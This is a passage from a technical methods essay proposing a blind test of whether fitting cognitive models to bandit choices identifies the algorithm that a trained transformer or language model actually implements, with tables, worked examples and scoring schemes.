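They trained six-layer transformers to copy UCB on bandits with four options, Q-learning in small random environments, and an optimal planner for a task they designed. In that task, the agent must guess a hidden answer and can first pay to consult tools that give unreliable clues. The table shows the average distance from each algorithm. The UCB figure for longer runs is calculated from the increase they report.

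| Algorithm | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained network, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal planner | 0.018 | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| UCB | 0.009 | 0.490 | 0.019 |
| Q-learning | 0.016 | 0.408 | 0.067 |

So training can bring a network very close to its source algorithm. However, the training runs for UCB and Q-learning had at most 16 steps, far fewer than most bandit experiments, and doubling the length made the Q-learning error about four times as large.

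In other experiments, Wu and colleagues used reward to train networks on the tool task, with no algorithm to copy. They measured each network's distance from several strategies on 4,096 histories chosen before they looked at the networks. A network rewarded for correct final answers was closest to the optimal planner, at a distance of 0.043. Its distance from a planner that looks only one query ahead was 0.182. A network rewarded for immediate progress was closest to the one-query planner, at a distance of 0.047.

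These figures also show what happens when the best candidate is missing. Wu and colleagues later added a planner that looks two queries ahead, which was 0.081 from the network rewarded for final answers. Without the optimal planner, the two-query planner would have been the closest match. Without either of them, the closest would have been the one-query planner at 0.182, and only the size of that distance would have suggested that something was wrong.

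Wu and colleagues also prove a condition for trusting the nearest candidate. If a network is within a distance ε of one candidate, and every pair of candidates is more than 2ε apart, then no other candidate can be closer. In the earlier example with two short histories, Thompson sampling and the best softmax model differed by 0.033. A network 0.009 from Thompson sampling would meet the condition, since 2 × 0.009 = 0.018 is less than 0.033, but a network 0.018 away would not, and could be closer to the softmax model.

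### Choosing the networks

The full test needs several kinds of network, because researchers know their algorithms in different ways. Four would cover the main cases.

| Network | How to make it | Intended algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| AD on Q-learning | Train on complete bandit histories from a learner with fixed α and β | Rescorla-Wagner model with softmax |
| AD on UCB | Train on complete histories from one UCB formula | The same formula |
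| DPT | Train on options that win or lose, with all success rates equally common | Thompson sampling with uniform priors |
| Temporal-difference transformer | Set the weights by hand and add softmax | The batch update that the weights carry out |

In a bandit, Q-learning becomes the Rescorla-Wagner model because there are no later states to consider. For UCB, the researcher has to specify the exact formula because published versions differ. For an option tried n times by trial t, Lin and colleagues used a bonus of √(1/n) when options win or lose, while Wu and colleagues used 1.5 √(ln(t + 1)/n). If the option has been tried 4 times by trial 16, these bonuses are 0.5 and 1.26.

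The temporal-difference transformer is a useful test case because its rule is known exactly but is not a standard candidate. In the construction by Wang, Blaser and colleagues, each layer averages its updates over the entire record. If every option has one feature of its own and future rewards don't count, the value of option k after L layers works out to

$$V_k = \bar{r}_k\left[1 - \left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{n_k}{n}\right)^{L}\right]$$

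where r̄ is the option's average reward, n_k the number of times the agent has tried it, and n the total number of tries. Suppose α is 0.5, there are three layers, A has won 6 of 9 tries and B has won its only try. A's value is 0.56 and B's is 0.14, although B has the higher average. With softmax added, the network would usually stay with the option it has tried most. A standard fit might report a tendency to repeat choices, which the network doesn't have as a separate mechanism. A network that chose actions itself would be a more natural test, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) may offer a starting point for building one.

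The researcher should train several copies of each network from different random starting weights. In one of Wu and colleagues' settings, three of five copies were closest to the one-query planner, and the other two were closest to a strategy that seeks the largest reduction in uncertainty.

### Measuring the networks before fitting them

Before fitting any models, the researcher compares each trained network's choice probabilities with those of its intended algorithm on two sets of histories. The first set should come from the network's own choices, with histories as long as those in the planned experiment. The second should contain histories on which the candidate models disagree most, since ordinary runs may include few of them.

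For DPT, the researcher can also check the two Bayesian conditions, preferably by measuring how much individual probabilities change. Wu and colleagues did this for networks trained by reward on the tool task. Reordering the clues without changing what they implied changed the probabilities by an average total variation distance of about 0.015. Chen, Du and colleagues tested only whether the average change was zero, so their results for DPT can't be compared with this figure.

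The measured probabilities then serve as the answer key, and the intended algorithm is only a label for them.

### Collecting choices and fitting them blind

The amount of data should match published experiments. Schubert and colleagues collected 50 runs of 96 choices from Claude, and Wang and colleagues collected 200 runs of 100 choices from each language model in each condition. A researcher could easily generate far more data from a small transformer, but a larger sample can change which cognitive model is selected.

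Suppose a network chooses A with probability 0.629 where its source algorithm would choose it with probability 0.62. The source algorithm's log-likelihood is then about 0.00017 lower per choice, on average, than that of a model that matches the network exactly. Over 4,800 choices the loss is 0.8, too little to justify another parameter under BIC. Over 500,000 choices it is about 86, so a more flexible model that captured the network's deviation would easily beat the true source.

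The analysts should receive only the choices and rewards, not details of how the networks were trained. One group gets a candidate set that includes the intended algorithm, and another gets the same set without it. The groups have to be separate because anyone who saw both sets could identify the intended algorithm by comparing them.

The other candidates should be ones that researchers really use. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares Thompson sampling, UCB, a hybrid of strategies, a softmax-like rule and trained recurrent networks. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, uses an extended Rescorla-Wagner model for seven tasks:

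$$p(k) \propto \exp(a V_k + b S_k + c I_k)$$

Here V is the option's value, learned with separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors. S is 1 if the option was the last choice and 0 otherwise, and I is the number of times the agent has chosen it before. The starting value is also a free parameter, which makes six in total. This model is flexible enough to produce behavior similar to that of the other candidates. If c is negative, it favors options it has tried less, much as UCB does, and if c is positive, its choices become more consistent over a run, much like those of Thompson sampling.

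Some analysts could work without a candidate list. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) fitted choices with a recurrent network trained with a penalty on the information it carries from one trial to the next. The network has five internal variables, each with its own update rule, and the penalty shuts down the unnecessary ones. They tested it on 1,000 simulated sessions of 500 trials from a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.3. Two variables stayed active and closely followed the agent's two values. As in Q-learning, each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding option. The method also recovered the different update rules of a second kind of learner.

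This would be a good way to look for a rule nobody had thought of, but the test used 500,000 choices, about 100 times as many as Schubert and colleagues collected from Claude. A Thompson sampler would also be harder to recover than Q-learning, because for two options it needs four counts rather than two values.

### Fitting the source algorithm as a control

If analysts fail to identify a network's algorithm, the cause could be the network, the task or the fit. To find out, the researcher also runs each intended algorithm as an ordinary program, on the same tasks and for the same number of trials. The analysts fit the programs' choices in the same way, without knowing which records came from a network.

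If fitting can't identify the program either, the task doesn't separate the candidates well enough or the fitting procedure is faulty. If fitting identifies the program but not the network, either their choice probabilities differ or their records differ by chance, because fitting uses only choices and rewards.

The difference might still be trivial, since a single departure from plain UCB is enough to rule it out in a fit. Adding random errors to the program at the network's error rate would show whether the fit can handle small departures.

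The table gives the most likely reading of each result when the intended algorithm is on the list.

| Program identified? | Network identified as the intended algorithm? | Network close to the intended algorithm? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The fit works for this network and task |
| Yes | Yes | No | The fit found the nearest candidate and missed the departure |
| Yes | No | No | Training produced a different algorithm, and the fit may be right to reject the intended one |
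| Yes | No | Yes | The fit reacts too strongly to small departures |
| No | No | Yes or no | The task or the fit cannot identify the algorithm |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Chance, or a bias toward this candidate |

When the list of models omits the intended algorithm, the right answer is usually "none of these". The test should allow this answer, because an analyst who has to name a listed model will be wrong in that case. The test should also allow it when the list includes the intended algorithm, because otherwise an analyst could score well on the list that omits it by rejecting every model.

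### Scoring the analysts

The selection rate is the share of fits in which the analyst picks the right candidate, or answers "none of these" when the right candidate isn't on the list. The researcher should report this rate separately for each network and each version of the list, along with how often analysts pick a wrong candidate. With five candidates and the option to reject them all, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

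A second score measures how well the fitted model predicts the network's choice probabilities on new tasks. The researcher holds the fitted parameters constant and calculates the average total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, using histories from tasks with different reward probabilities or more trials. This score gives partial credit when the fitting procedure selects the wrong model but that model's predictions are nearly right.

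The fitted model should also generate complete runs of its own, since good predictions of the next choice don't guarantee realistic behavior. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), even Centaur failed to switch in some simulated runs of a task where the better of two options changes partway through.

A third score compares the model with the network's internal activity. If the winning model contains a value for each option, the researcher looks for those values in the activity, changes one, and checks whether the network's choices change as the model predicts. For example, a softmax learner with β = 5 and values of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B chooses A with probability 0.62. Raising A's value to 0.7 should increase that probability to 0.73. Blocking attention to particular trials can test which parts of the history matter. This score should stay separate from the other two because a model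 can have the right update rule without describing the network's internal steps.

Changing the input can also test a model's predictions. Wu and colleagues raised the number of remaining queries from two to four while keeping the evidence the same. This shifted choice probabilities by 0.204 for the optimal planner, 0.187 for the network rewarded for final answers, and only 0.021 for the network rewarded for immediate progress. The result supports their classification more strongly than a ranking would, because the number of remaining queries shouldn't affect the choices of a planner that looks only one query ahead.

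### Separating a wrong model from noisy choices

To answer "none of these" with confidence, an analyst has to know whether a poor fit comes from a wrong model or from randomness in the agent's choices. Luo and colleagues' approach to the Horizon Task can help here too. If a flexible neural network predicts new choices much better than the best candidate model does, the candidate has missed some structure.

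One test of this method used 300 simulated agents on the two-step task. The agents followed three different rules: a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, a habit of repeating past actions, and random choice with a bias toward one hand. The researchers pretended to know only one rule at a time and judged it misspecified for an agent if a recurrent network predicted the agent's choices better. They classified about 86% of agents correctly with the network and about 70% with logistic regression. But they had trained the network on other agents that followed the same three rules, so the method might do worse on a transformer with an unfamiliar rule.

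They used a second sign of noise, the point at which further training starts to make predictions of new choices worse. Noisier agents reached this point earlier, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. They then applied both checks to 54 people. The standard model predicted choices less well for people with lower IQ scores, but the recurrent network didn't improve predictions more for them than for others. They tentatively concluded that these people's choices were noisier rather than based on a different rule.

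With people, the recurrent network only estimates how predictable the choices are. With a transformer, the researcher can calculate this exactly. If p is the network's true choice probability and q is the fitted model's prediction, the model's average loss per choice is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log q] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

H is the unavoidable loss from the randomness of the choices, and D is the extra loss from using the wrong model. Suppose the network chooses A with probability 0.92 and the fitted model predicts 0.77. The total loss is about 0.36, of which H is 0.28 and D is 0.08. The full test could therefore also show whether recurrent networks can estimate H and D correctly from the choices alone.

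### What changes with a language model

The same fits are harder to interpret for a language model, partly because of the prompt. A small transformer receives actions and rewards in a fixed code, while a language model reads text, which can describe the same history in many ways. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on their tool task. Again, which planner the model resembled depended on whether they rewarded it for final answers or for immediate progress, and rewording the prompts didn't change this. When they shuffled the descriptions of the tools, the model earned much less reward and no longer resembled either planner. So a language model's strategy can stay the same when the prompt is reworded, at least after training on the task. But the prompts stated how reliable each tool was, and the model had to choose from a fixed set of actions. A researcher who fits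 an untrained model's choices should repeat the fit with several wordings.

Mixed training data is a more basic problem. An ordinary language model has learned from text by many authors, so there is no single source algorithm to check the fitted model against. The language model might follow different strategies in different runs, and one set of fitted parameters may then describe none of them.

Written reasoning adds another source of variation. When a model reasons before choosing, its choice probability is an average over all the texts it might have written. Suppose the model calculates UCB scores in half of these texts and compares average rewards in the other half. If A has won 6 of 10 tries and B has won 1 of 2, the model chooses B after the UCB texts and A after the others. It then picks each option half the time, which looks like random choice even though every text follows a clear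 rule. The researcher also has to estimate the overall probability from many outputs. With 100 samples, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, more than the difference between softmax and Thompson sampling in the example with short histories.

Sampling settings can change the fitted parameters without any change in the model. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the software squares the choice probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model chooses by softmax with β = 5, the fit will return β = 10. A perfect Thompson sampler that should choose A with probability 8/13 (about 0.62) will choose it with probability 64/89 (about 0.72), so its choices no longer follow Thompson sampling. Settings that discard unlikely outputs can remove rare exploratory choices altogether.

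Bandit tasks also mix two abilities, gathering information and drawing conclusions from it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates them in its task and finds that the separation matters for comparing people with language models. A language model that judges the evidence well but rarely explores could look like a slow learner when a cognitive model is fitted to its bandit choices.

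A useful intermediate step would be to test a language model trained to copy a known algorithm, which would introduce text prompts while keeping the source algorithm known. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen to copy the optimal planner, and it ended up closer to the planner than the versions trained by reward. With such a model, researchers could then allow written reasoning and different sampling settings one at a time to see when the fits fail.

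### What failure or success would mean

If analysts reliably identified the programs but misidentified the transformers, including those whose algorithms differ clearly from every listed model, we could not generally infer that the best-fitting model is the algorithm a system runs. Studies of language models that rely on the same kind of fit would need other evidence for their claims about mechanism.

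It wouldn't show that those claims are false, because a language model might follow something like the Rescorla-Wagner model even if DPT doesn't. Defenders of fitting could say that small transformers trained on a single type of task are unusual, and that the failures come from features such as shrinking updates. That objection is fair if the failures are limited to DPT, but much weaker if they occur in all four networks. Even in the first case, a researcher who doesn't know a language model's algorithm can't assume that it lacks those features.

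Success would be less conclusive than failure. Identifying the right algorithm when it is on the list shows that the fit can choose among the listed models, but nobody knows whether a language model's algorithm is on any list. The results from tests that leave the intended algorithm off the list are therefore more relevant to language models.

Suppose a language model's update rule has a 20% chance of being close to one of the candidates. When the right candidate is listed, suppose analysts name it 90% of the time. When it is missing, suppose they name a wrong one 30% of the time. Otherwise they answer "none of these". If they name a candidate for the language model, the chance that they are right is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. Lowering the 30% figure to 5% raises that chance to about 82%. The test would measure these error rates on small transformers, but they could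 be higher for language models, whose choices also depend on wording, reasoning and sampling.
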